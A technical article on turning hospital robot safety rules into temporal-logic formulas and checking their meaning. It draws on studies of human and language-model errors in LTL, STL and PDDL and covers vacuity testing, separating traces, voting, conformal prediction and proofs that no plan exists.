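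If the engineer mistakenly writes the disinfection rule with `U`, the formula rules out ending the day with a waste run. A reviewer who reads `U` as weak until will think the formula matches what the staff asked for and will approve it.

Other people thought that p has to stop when q starts. On that reading, `¬medicine U disinfected` would require the robot to be handling medicine at the moment it is disinfected. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents an LTL tutor based on these misconceptions, and the slides for the paper begin by contrasting this reading of "until" with the correct one.

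### "Exactly once"

One of the hardest questions asked for a formula saying that the red light is on in exactly one state. A popular wrong answer was

`F (red ∧ X G ¬red)`.

This formula only says that there is a last time the light is on. If the engineer used the same form to let the robot enter the operating wing exactly once, a robot that entered ten times and then stayed out would comply, because the tenth entry satisfies the formula. Twelve of the 57 students gave this kind of answer, as did three of the 11 and several researchers, including two who worked in formal methods. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. They suggest that designers could add a version of "eventually" that applies to the *first* state where something happens, which seems to be what these people meant.

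The paper also mislabels a wrong answer that some students gave, `(G red) U ¬red`, as unsatisfiable. An until formula is true as soon as its second part holds, so every trace in which the light is off at the start satisfies this one.

The study used infinite traces, whereas planners mostly use finite ones. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended it to finite-trace LTL (LTLf) in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They collected five sets of survey data over three years and again found several mistakes, even among experts.

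### Can people judge a finished specification?

The hospital's safety officer will probably never write a formula, but may have to approve one. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL). The participants were 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each looked at 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid, where the blue team must fetch a flag and return home while avoiding the red team.

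A specification counted as valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. A specification that sent a blue robot to the flag and back but didn't keep it away from the red robots was invalid, because some plans that satisfied it would lose. A specification was also invalid if no plan could satisfy it. Participants chose between these three answers and earned 67 cents for each correct one.

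On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing at random among three answers. But half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants did lean towards approval. They were usually right about the valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. For a hospital, this bias is more dangerous than a bias towards rejection, because an under-constrained formula is likely to be approved. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan, although the task was to rule out every losing one. They found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on single traces.

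People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also searched the literature for papers claiming that temporal logic makes AI systems easier for people to interpret. None of the 25 papers they found had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

The 45 per cent figure reflects more than how well people understand STL, because participants also had to learn a game and think through every plan a specification allowed, which is hard in any language. But the specifications were no longer than a paragraph, and Siu told MIT News that those in real systems are much longer. Better teaching is an obvious remedy, and Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*.

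### Parsing, solving and meaning the right thing

Language models make mistakes of the same kinds, but researchers often measure them differently. Here are four formulas that a model might produce for the disinfection rule:

| Formula | Does it parse? | Can the robot still deliver medicine? | Does it mean the right thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G (waste → (¬medicine W disinfected)` | no, a bracket is missing | – | – |
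| `G ¬medicine` | yes | no | no |
| `waste → (¬medicine W disinfected)` | yes | yes | no |
| `G (waste → (¬medicine W disinfected))` | yes | yes | yes |

A parser rejects the first formula, and the engineer should suspect the second when the planner finds no plan, but the third passes both tests. Solvability is a particularly bad test of whether a safety rule has the intended meaning, because weakening a rule never removes a plan. A model that left out every safety rule would do very well on a benchmark that only checked whether a planner could solve its output.

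Planetarium, a benchmark that Zuo and colleagues released in 2024, is the best-known measurement of this gap. It tests whether models can turn descriptions of planning problems into PDDL by comparing their output with a correct version. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste cite its finding that 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs parsed but only 24.8 per cent were correct.

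Newer models have mostly closed the gap on simple problems of this sort. Small models can still show it, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, found with their benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench. They tested four open models on 1,000 problems from 13 domains. They then trained the models on correct examples and let them revise their outputs with error messages from a validator and a planner. Each cell gives the result before and after both steps:

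| Model | Parses | A planner can solve it | Overlap with the facts in the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% → 85% | 10% → 81% | 53% → 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% → 83% | 25% → 79% | 62% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 85% → 90% | 32% → 58% | 34% → 57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 70% → 79% | 38% → 38% | 40% → 32% |

According to the paper, the middle column is a share of the outputs that parse. The paper's other figures fit better if the column is a share of all outputs, so the exact values are uncertain.

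Before training, Llama got about half of the facts right, but a planner could solve only a tenth of its problems. One missing fact is often enough to make a problem unsolvable. If a model leaves out the fact that a road connects two towns, for example, no truck can make the delivery. After training and feedback, GPT-OSS's problems had less in common with the correct versions, but a planner could solve as many of them as before.

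The benchmark's feedback works well when the model omits a road, or a door on the hospital's map, because the robot may then have no route to the ward, and when the planner fails, the model gets a hint about what is missing. The feedback wouldn't help if the model omitted the isolation rule, because this gives the robot an extra route, and the revision stops as soon as a planner finds a plan.

### What one extra sentence does

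Most benchmarks for formalizers contain no rules about how to reach the goal. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added a constraint to each of 100 problems about stacking blocks (BlocksWorld) and 100 about finding a coin in a house (CoinCollector). The constraints were usually a single sentence, such as one requiring whoever moves the red block to move the yellow block immediately afterwards. Seven models had to produce a plan directly or write the problem in a formal language for a solver. The researchers then checked whether the resulting plan was correct in a simulation that included the constraint.

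The languages were PDDL, PDDL3, LTL and SMT. SMT stands for *satisfiability modulo theories*, a general way to state constraints on numbers and other data, and here the models wrote Python programs that called an SMT solver. These are the shares of correct plans for the coin problems when the model had one attempt. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model:

| What the model wrote | Average of seven models, without the constraint | Average, with the constraint | Gemini-3-Flash, without | Gemini-3-Flash, with |
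|---|---|---|---|---|
| a plan | 85% | 45% | 93% | 57% |
| LTL | 67% | 27% | 97% | 36% |
| PDDL | 55% | 25% | 90% | 52% |
| PDDL3 | 37% | 17% | 93% | 48% |
| SMT | 37% | 21% | 75% | 40% |

Adding a one-sentence constraint roughly halved the models' average scores, whatever type of output they wrote. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the seven, lost between 35 and 61 percentage points. On the blocks problems with the constraint, 74 per cent of its plans were correct when it first wrote PDDL without the constraint and then edited it, compared with 60 per cent when it wrote everything at once. Newer models may do better.

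The LTL row is hard to compare with the others because Huang and colleagues tested LTL only on the coin problems, left out constraints that change the starting situation, and gave the models a more detailed prompt. The prompt listed the kinds of formula needed and included worked examples. In one example, "The agent must visit the bathroom before visiting the bedroom" becomes `(!bedroom) U bathroom`, where `!` means "not" and `U` is the strong until. This formula requires the robot to visit the bathroom even if it has no other reason to enter either room. Some people would read the sentence that way, but others would only mean that the robot may not visit the bedroom first.

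A correct plan also doesn't prove that the formula was correct, because a solver may happen to return a compliant plan even if the model left the constraint out. Huang and colleagues examined 20 correct plans and found no such case, so they regard the problem as negligible. But with a sample of 20, the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

### When one sentence stands for hundreds of facts

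Hospital rules often cover many things at once. An engineer can say "treat all even-numbered rooms on floors 3 to 9 as isolation rooms" in one sentence, but a PDDL file may need a separate line for each room.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested how problem size affects formalizers. They first used block problems described one fact at a time. Gemini 3 Flash translated all of them correctly, even with 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model, translated more than 70 per cent correctly up to 80 blocks but only 30 per cent at 100. When the researchers gave it one sentence at a time, it translated everything correctly, so its errors came from the length of the text rather than the individual facts.

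Size did reduce accuracy when a short description stood for a large problem. The researchers wrote 270 such problems in four domains, and even the strongest models sometimes lost more than half of their accuracy as the problems grew. The decline varied by domain. In a domain about serving sandwiches to children, Gemini correctly translated 80 per cent of the problems with 300 children but could not complete those with 1,000.

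They then asked the models to write a short Python program that generates the PDDL file. This way, the strongest models made no mistakes at any size in the benchmark, and weaker ones improved. The program for the hospital's even-numbered rooms would be a loop of a few lines. A mistake in the loop could affect every room. Qwen's remaining errors in the sandwich domain were all in the loop that assigned children to places. Still, a person can check a short program more easily than several hundred lines of PDDL.

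These results differ oddly from those of Huang and colleagues, who found that Gemini-3-Flash solved only 72 per cent of problems with 50 blocks by writing PDDL, even without a constraint. One likely reason is that their models also had to describe the actions, whereas Jiang and colleagues supplied that description. The comparison is rough because the two studies also scored answers differently. But it suggests that a hospital should have engineers write and test the description of the robot's actions once, and use a language model only for what changes.

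### Do errors rise with expressivity?

More expressive languages offer more ways to write a wrong formula, so people and models may make more mistakes in them. To test this, researchers would have to express the same rules in each language. Even then, the languages would usually differ in more than expressivity. For example, one may have less familiar notation, or a model may have seen fewer examples of it in training.

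The human studies provide little evidence about expressivity, because each used one logic at a time. Greenman and colleagues cite two earlier studies that compare temporal languages, but in their own results people often fail with formulas of three or four symbols, which use little of what LTL can express. Notation doesn't fully explain the errors either. Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some in indented English. Participants preferred the English, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Longer and more deeply nested specifications did not significantly reduce accuracy, but lengths ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols.

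For language models, the closest thing to a fair test is the comparison between PDDL and PDDL3. PDDL3 is the richer of the two, and Huang and colleagues used both for the same problems. They also measured what happened when a model could correct its code up to three times after an error message. The table gives the average share of correct plans across the seven models, always with the constraint:

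| Problems and method | PDDL | PDDL3 | PDDL, corrected | PDDL3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocks, written at once | 28% | 23% | 32% | 27% |
| blocks, written and then edited | 31% | 26% | 37% | 35% |
| coin, written at once | 25% | 17% | 28% | 26% |
| coin, written and then edited | 29% | 19% | 30% | 29% |

At first, the models did worse in PDDL3, the richer language, in all four rows. After they corrected their code, the gap was unchanged in the first row, about half as large in the second, and mostly gone in both coin rows. Error messages mostly reveal code that a program can't process and rarely show whether a constraint has the right meaning, so much of PDDL3's disadvantage seems to come from its syntax. Huang and colleagues think the models had seen too little PDDL3 in training, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by training a model on more of it. DeepSeek also changed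 some of its models during the study, so a few of the PDDL3 results may come from different versions.

Saraiva and Kirste separated syntax from expressivity more cleanly. They had two open models describe 2,550 planning problems, none with safety rules, in two ways. In one, the model wrote a PDDL file. In the other, it built the same problem by calling tools such as "declare an object" or "declare a goal". A planning library rejected any tool call that didn't fit the domain.

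| Model | Wrong when writing PDDL | Wrong when calling tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.5% | 0.6% |

The models could state the same problems with the tools or by writing the PDDL file themselves, but writing the file produced about nine times as many errors in one case and about thirty times as many in the other. Errors also became more frequent as the problems grew when the models wrote the file, but not when they used the tools. The problem descriptions followed fixed templates, so a nurse's wording would probably cause more mistakes with both methods.

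Unfamiliar names can matter as much as unfamiliar syntax. Huang and colleagues replaced every name in the block problems with a meaningless one, so that "stack" might become "action3". Gemini-3-Flash did no worse on problems without constraints, but on problems with constraints its share of correct plans fell from 60 to 31 per cent, although the language and logic were unchanged. Meaningful names don't always help people. Siu and colleagues describe research from the 1990s in which trained computer scientists reasoned less strictly about specifications that mentioned real things, because they relied on what they knew about those things. Someone who reads `disinfected` in a formula may likewise assume that picking up waste makes it false, whether or not the domain description says so.

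Python can express far more than PDDL, yet the models in Jiang, Huang and colleagues' study made fewer errors when they wrote Python. They had surely seen a lot of it in training, and the programs were much shorter than the files they produced. Huang and colleagues' SMT programs were also in Python but did badly. For those, the model had to spell out step by step how every action changes the world, which a PDDL planner works out from the action descriptions. The amount a model has to write may therefore matter more than how much the language can express.

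None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of expressivity. A better experiment would use a logic and a fragment of it with the same notation, and ask people and models to write rules that both can express. If they made more mistakes with the full logic, expressivity would be the most likely cause.

Even that experiment would leave out errors caused by a language that can't express the requirement. Greenman and colleagues only used sentences that LTL can express, so nobody had to invent a substitute like the battery rule. Some students would have done so unnecessarily, since seven answers in the first two rounds wrongly claimed that a sentence could not be expressed in LTL.

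Huang and colleagues' list of mistakes allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. Once the models had corrected their syntax, their most common mistakes in PDDL were leaving out or wrongly defining fluents they had to add to state the constraint, like `contaminated` in the compiled disinfection rule. In PDDL3, the most common mistake was to omit the constraints section or use it incorrectly. PDDL3 did worst on rules about the states a plan passes through, even though that section was designed for them.

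## How can a formula with the wrong meaning be caught?

To catch a formula with the wrong meaning, an engineer has to compare it with something else, such as the domain description, an example of the robot's behaviour, the staff's original sentence or a second translation of that sentence. Each comparison catches only some mistakes.

### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

A plan that just delivers medicine satisfies the disinfection rule only because the robot never touches waste. This is called *vacuous* satisfaction. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Ilan Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem and an efficient test for it in 2001. Under the general definition Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi gave in 2003, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it has no effect on the result.

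To test the disinfection rule,

`G (waste → (¬medicine W disinfected))`,

the engineer replaces the part in the inner brackets with "false". What remains can only hold if there is never any waste, so the formula becomes `G ¬waste`. Any other replacement would be easier to satisfy, so if the formula still holds with "false", that part makes no difference. The delivery plan still complies after the replacement, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. The safe four-action plan from the first section (pick up waste, drop it, disinfect, pick up medicine) no longer complies, so in that plan the second half of the rule matters.

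Many deliveries involve no waste, so a vacuous result for one plan is usually harmless. A rule that is vacuous for every plan the domain allows is more suspicious. Omitting `G`, the most common mistake in the previous section, makes the rule vacuous in this way. The rule then applies only at the first instant, when the tray is empty, so replacing its second half with "false" does not change the result for any plan.

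The test also catches the modelling error from the first section, where the engineer forgets that the robot is no longer disinfected after picking up waste. If the engineer replaces `¬medicine` with "false", the rule requires the robot to be disinfected whenever it handles waste. The rule still holds because `disinfected` is always true in that model. It therefore holds whatever the robot does with medicine, which should make the engineer check the domain description.

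Such mistakes are common in hardware design. Beer and colleagues, quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), reported that in their experience typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

*LASA* (2025), a paper on generating properties for chip verification, restates a theorem that a vacuity test takes time at most proportional to the time for an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. For the disinfection rule, that means about seven checks, one for each part. Commercial model checkers now include vacuity checking as a standard step, but *Bounded Loops* points out that the hand-written checks and test suites used to control software agents have no equivalent.

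The test misses formulas in which every part matters but the meaning is still wrong, such as one that uses `U` instead of `W`. It also misses `G (waste → ¬medicine)`, which every plan satisfies if the robot has a single tray. Replacing `¬medicine` with "false" would rule out all waste runs, and replacing `waste` with "true" would rule out all deliveries, so the formula passes the test. The engineer can find this mistake by checking whether the formula excludes any plan that the domain allows. If it excludes none, it is either redundant or wrong.

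*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies a stricter test to a single recorded trace. The test replaces each basic statement in turn, including the rule's condition. For the disinfection rule, removing the condition about waste leaves `G (¬medicine W disinfected)`, which applies whether or not there has been any waste. The safe four-action plan satisfies even this formula, so the plan doesn't show that the condition matters. To show that, the engineer needs an example that the original rule allows but the version without the condition forbids, such as one in which the robot stands idle until its disinfection wears off and then picks up medicine.

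### Asking the staff about examples

Most nurses can't say whether a rule needs `W` or `U`, but they can say whether the robot may end its shift after a waste run without being disinfected. The engineer can therefore choose between formulas by showing the staff traces that some of the formulas allow and others forbid:

| Formula | Waste run, then end of shift | Waste run, then medicine without disinfection |
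|---|---|---|
| `G (waste → (¬medicine W disinfected))` | allowed | forbidden |
| `G (waste → (¬medicine U disinfected))` | forbidden | forbidden |
| `waste → (¬medicine W disinfected)` | allowed | allowed |
| `G (waste → ¬medicine)` | allowed | allowed |

If the staff accept the first trace and reject the second, only the correct formula is left.

A solver can compare formulas A and B by searching for a trace that satisfies one but not the other. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent. The search should include the domain description, because otherwise the solver may return a trace that the robot could never produce.

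Infinite traces can also be shown this way. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) restates the result that if an LTL formula has a satisfying trace, it has one that eventually repeats a fixed loop. The engineer can draw that trace as a beginning followed by a loop. Greenman and colleagues' survey used such traces, with four states followed by a fifth that repeats forever.

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) uses separating traces without involving the staff. It compares two specifications as automata, and if it finds a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, a language model uses that trace to suggest a change to the formula. This works if one of the specifications is known to be right. If both are guesses, the trace shows only that they differ, and someone still has to decide which behaviour is acceptable.

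A separating trace can expose a mistake only if the engineer has a second formula to compare. The engineer can create more candidates by deliberately introducing common mistakes, such as removing a `G` or swapping `W` and `U`, and then ask the staff about the resulting separating traces. This doesn't catch a misunderstanding that nobody thought to include.

### Translating the formula back into English

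Another test is to have a language model translate the formula into English and compare the result with the original sentence. This is quick, and people who can't read formulas can take part. It should catch a wrong room, a missing condition or a deadline of 100 minutes instead of 10.

Translating a formula back into English is less reliable for catching mistakes that don't show up in English. A natural translation of `waste → (¬medicine W disinfected)` is "If the robot handles waste, it must handle no medicine until disinfected." This matches the staff's rule almost word for word, although the formula lacks the `G` it needs. The same sentence could describe the version with `U`. A more literal translation would say "If the robot is handling waste at the very start of the trace", which sounds odd enough for a nurse to question.

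*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well back-translation detects errors. GPT-5.2 translated each formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 compared the result with the original instruction for logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The paper also tested asking a model directly whether the formula matched the instruction, and checking whether five separate translations agreed.

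The formulas came from two translators. GPT-5.2 wrote STL formulas and got nearly half of them wrong. A smaller model, trained for the task, wrote formulas in SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations between objects, and got about 15 per cent wrong. The table shows how often each test rated a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Test | STL | SpaTiaL |
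|---|---|---|
| translating back into English | 63% | 87% |
| asking a model directly | 63% | 89% |
| agreement among five translations | 66% | 87% |
| back-translation and agreement combined | 71% | 92% |

Back-translation did no better than asking a model directly, so it seems to add little when a language model does the comparing. It may still help human reviewers, whom the study didn't test. All the tests did much worse on STL, where the translator made more mistakes and the engineer would need the tests most.

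### Voting among translations

*Equivalence voting* samples several translations from a language model, groups those that are logically equivalent and keeps a formula from the largest group. In SELP, the drone and robot planner described earlier, Wu and colleagues have a model explain and paraphrase each command 20 times, then sample 10 formulas for each paraphrase. The program Spot tests which of the 200 formulas are equivalent.

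One example is the command "Once you've visited A, the following step requires you to visit B". Most of the translations shown require the drone to visit B immediately after A, but don't require it to visit A at all. One instead requires the drone to visit both places, in that order, and the vote discards it.

Wu and colleagues argue that a model that is right more than half the time can give high confidence through majority voting. Suppose each of five translations is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A correct majority needs three, four or five correct translations, so its probability is

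`10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84`.

With 25 independent translations, the chance of a correct majority would be about 98 per cent. If each translation were right with probability only 0.4, a vote among five would produce a correct majority 32 per cent of the time. Even without a majority, the correct translations could still form the largest group if the wrong ones all differed from one another.

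These calculations assume that the translations are independent, but translations of the same sentence by the same model are not. Suppose the model always translates 70 per cent of the hospital's sentences correctly and always makes the same mistake on each of the others. Each translation is still right with probability 0.7, but the five translations of any one sentence are either all right or all wrong, so the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, however many translations it includes. If a model translates every "until" as strong until, all its translations will give the same wrong disinfection formula, and the vote will select it.

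Wang and colleagues' results show that shared errors are common. When their five STL translations agreed, 37.5 per cent were still wrong. Disagreement is a useful warning, since 77.8 per cent were wrong when the translations disagreed. The 37.5 per cent figure may be somewhat too high, because the benchmark has conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, so a sensible translation can count as an error. Its equivalence checker also handles only certain kinds of rewriting, such as changes in the order of conditions, and might reject a correct formula written in an unexpected way.

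Paraphrasing, as in SELP, makes the translations more varied, but a paraphrase can repeat a misreading. Using models from different companies might help more, unless training on similar text leads them to make the same mistakes.

### Deciding when to ask for help

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a rough measure of confidence into a guarantee at a level the user chooses. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when a translator should ask for help. The system builds an LTL formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it queries GPT-4o ten times and counts how often each answer occurs.

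Before using the system, the researchers calibrate it on 200 instructions with known formulas. For each instruction, they find the correct piece that the models chose least often. If that piece appeared in three answers out of ten, the instruction gets a score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. For a target of 95 per cent, they sort the 200 scores from lowest to highest and use the 191st as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, the system keeps every answer that appears at least three times out of ten.

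The 191st score works because, if the new instruction comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 191 is 191/201, or slightly more than 95 per cent. When its score is that low, the answers the system keeps include the correct piece at every step.

If only one answer remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it consults a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps the answers that both models support. It asks a person only if there is still more than one. The researchers also tested a version without the second model:

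| Target | Correct | Instructions that needed a person | Correct, one model | Instructions that needed a person, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The second model made little difference to accuracy but greatly reduced the need for human help. Each target had only about 200 test translations, so small deviations from the target are unsurprising.

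Most of the remaining errors were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o put the "stay there" requirement outside the "eventually" operator, so the robot has to be at the monument from the start.

The guarantee is an average over instructions, so the chance that a particular formula is right may be above or below 95 per cent. It also assumes that new instructions resemble the calibration set. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery tasks and tested it on communication, conversation and exploration. The target was 95 per cent, but only 79.5 per cent of the translations were correct. The system asked for help with only 3.5 per cent of the instructions, so it failed to ask in most of the cases where it needed help.

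The system also relies on the person to choose the correct piece whenever it is offered. For the disinfection rule, the person might have to choose between two temporal operators, which is difficult even for many people trained in logic. A separating trace would be easier to judge.

Finally, whoever writes the calibration formulas decides what counts as correct. One instruction told a robot to avoid a region "until" it reached a street "while" making a delivery. The researchers saw that it had two reasonable readings, each with a different formula. They chose the one they had intended and counted the other as wrong. If a hospital's engineer calibrated the system with formulas that use strong until, the system could reach its 95 per cent target and still regularly forbid the robot to end a shift after a waste run.

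Wang and colleagues use a related method to decide whether to accept or withhold a finished formula. They limit the share of all instructions for which the system accepts a wrong formula. With a limit of 10 per cent, the system accepted 34.7 per cent of the STL formulas. If errors reached that limit, about 29 per cent of the accepted formulas (10/34.7) would be wrong. A hospital would probably care more about that figure than the 10 per cent. For LTL, where the translator got more than half of the formulas wrong, the system accepted no formulas at the same limit.

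### When the checks need a solver

The amount of computation these tests need depends on the logic. Vacuity checking repeats an ordinary verification check, while separating traces and equivalence voting both require deciding whether two formulas differ. For LTL, this problem is PSPACE-complete but usually quick to solve for short formulas such as the disinfection rule. SELP's 200 translations form 19,900 pairs, but the program can avoid most of the comparisons by testing each new formula against one member of each group of equivalent formulas.

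For some richer logics, no general test for equivalence exists. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to "false", so a program that could always decide equivalence could also decide satisfiability. As described earlier, no program can always decide satisfiability for metric temporal logic with exact delays over dense time, or for HyperLTL formulas of the form "for every trace there is a trace". The weaker privacy rule, which lets the robot vary its route, has this second form.

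An engineer who chooses such a logic to avoid a substitute therefore loses some of the best ways to check the formula's meaning. Back-translation still works, and the staff can discuss examples the engineer writes by hand, but nobody can rely on a solver to find an example that distinguishes two readings. Poor tractability can lead to poor semantic alignment even if the hospital has plenty of time to compute its plans.

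### Correct formulas that describe the wrong facts

A formula that expresses what the staff intended can still fail if its propositions don't match the building. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) defines each proposition as a region of the robot's state space. For example, `isolation` would be true when the robot's coordinates lie within certain limits. If the hospital moves its isolation room to another floor and nobody updates those limits, the robot can obey `G ¬isolation` while driving among infectious patients.

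This mismatch, the *predicate gap*, can also affect `disinfected`. Suppose the fluent becomes true when the robot completes its disinfection cycle. If the tank is empty, the cycle still finishes and the fluent becomes true, but the robot remains contaminated. A nurse reading the trace would see "disinfected: yes" and have no reason to object. To find the problem, somebody has to test the washing station or swab the robot.

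No test of a formula reliably reveals a rule that nobody stated. If the staff never mentioned fire exits, the English sentence, all five translations and the calibration data will probably omit them too. Showing the staff a varied sample of the plans that the specification allows might remind them, for instance if the robot waits in a fire-exit doorway in one plan. Kim and colleagues classify omitted constraints as a problem of semantic safety, along with wrongly identified goals and hallucinated affordances, which are actions on an object that a model wrongly treats as possible for the robot.

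*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey of 38 studies, found no system that could turn ambiguous requirements into verified, complete specifications for open-ended tasks. It also found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and tied to real meanings while keeping the agent useful. It ranks meaning-preserving translation among the most important open problems. Seven of its nine main claims have its lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields, so further research could change the exact error rates a great deal.

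### Can anyone write a broad safety specification?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the predicate gap in its definition of what a guarantee must cover. A guaranteed safe system needs a safety specification, a verifier and a *world model* that describes the system's environment. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and can leave out the rest. Where feasible, it should err on the side of caution.

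A broader specification therefore needs a model that covers more. "Never enter the isolation room" needs a floor plan and some allowance for steering errors. "Never harm a patient" would also need a model of how patients move, what frightens them and how their bodies respond to a drug that arrives late.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that the most serious threats, such as engineered pathogens, are too complex to model precisely enough. Cautious assumptions are only a partial answer. If the hospital's model assumes that any patient might fall when a robot comes near, the verifier will never approve a delivery to a ward.

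The definition also allows a set of specifications rather than one, which can help when the staff's intention is unclear. An engineer who can't tell whether the staff meant `W` or `U` could require every plan to satisfy both formulas. Any plan that satisfies the `U` version also satisfies the `W` version, so requiring both is the same as requiring the stricter `U` version. This is safe under either reading but may forbid plans the staff would accept.

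The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, led by David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. Its proposed applications included electricity grids and clinical trials, where engineers and doctors already agree on many of the limits a system must stay within. Success in these areas would be good evidence for narrow specifications, but the critics mainly object to much broader ones.

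## What should a planner do when the safety rules leave no plan?

A specification that forbids too much can leave the robot with no plan, and the checks in the previous section mainly find formulas that allow too much. Suppose a patient in the isolation room needs medicine. The isolation rule forbids the robot from entering the room, and the delivery rule requires it to hand over the medicine at the bed within ten minutes. No plan satisfies both rules, so the hospital has to decide what happens next.

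### Why the planner found nothing

A planner can come back empty-handed for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| the formulas contradict each other | `G ¬isolation` and `F isolation` | rewriting a formula |
| the rules conflict in this building | `G ¬isolation` and `F delivered`, when the robot can only deliver inside the room | changing a rule or the building |
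| the environment can force a violation | the robot could deliver through a hatch in the wall, but the hatch may jam | a more reliable hatch, or accepting some risk |
| the solver ran out of time or memory | the hatch works, but the solver has not found the plan that uses it | more time or a better solver |

A solver can test the rules without the domain description to check whether they contradict each other or only conflict because of the building. `G ¬isolation` and `F delivered` are consistent in this test, because neither formula specifies where a delivery takes place. If the building has a hatch that may jam, the solver can also look for a plan that works when nothing goes wrong. If it finds one but proves that no strategy works in every case, the failure is due to the environment.

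A timeout doesn't show that the rules contradict each other. If the planner reported it as a contradiction, the staff might let the robot into the isolation room when it could have used the hatch. For some problems, even unlimited time may not be enough to find out whether a plan exists. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) points out that planning is undecidable in general for systems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as position and battery charge. Because a planner's failure on such a problem doesn't show whether a plan exists, Sarwar proposes a separate analysis of what the system can reach within a fixed bound to prove that there is none.

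### Proving that no plan exists

A plan is easy to check. When no plan exists, a solver can prove it with a *certificate of unsolvability*, which a separate program verifies without repeating the search. One simple kind of certificate is a set of states that includes the initial state but no goal state, and no permitted action leads out of the set.

For the isolation conflict, the set could be all states where the robot is outside the isolation room and the patient has no medicine. The robot starts in this set. It can't enter the room, and it can only hand over the medicine at the bed, so no action takes it out of the set. The checker can confirm this by examining each action once, even if the set contains a billion states.

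Other conflicts may need much longer certificates. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that for most relevant planning languages they can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP equals PSPACE. Their own system covers temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap, so it suits rules with deadlines. It works in three steps:

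1. An encoder translates the planning problem into *timed automata*, which are finite automata with clocks.
2. A fast model checker searches the automata and produces a certificate.
3. A separate checker verifies the certificate.

The encoder and the certificate checker have machine-checked proofs of correctness. The model checker doesn't need one, because the certificate checker would reject a faulty certificate. But the program that writes out the general actions for each object is still unverified. And if the engineer left the hatch off the map, the system could correctly certify that no plan exists for the mapped building, even though one might exist for the real hospital.

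### Which rules are in conflict?

A proof that five rules can't all hold gives the staff little help in deciding what to change. They need a *minimal unsatisfiable core*, a set of rules that together leave no plan but would leave one if any single rule were removed. Some solvers supply a core directly. For others, *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests finding one by removing constraints one at a time.

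The table applies this method to the hospital's rules. Delivery counts as a rule here and there is no other goal, so without the delivery rule the robot can comply with the rest by staying at the dock.

| Rule removed | Do the remaining rules leave a plan? | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| return | no | stays out |
| distance | no | stays out |
| delivery | yes | goes back in |
| disinfection | no | stays out |
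| isolation | yes | goes back in |

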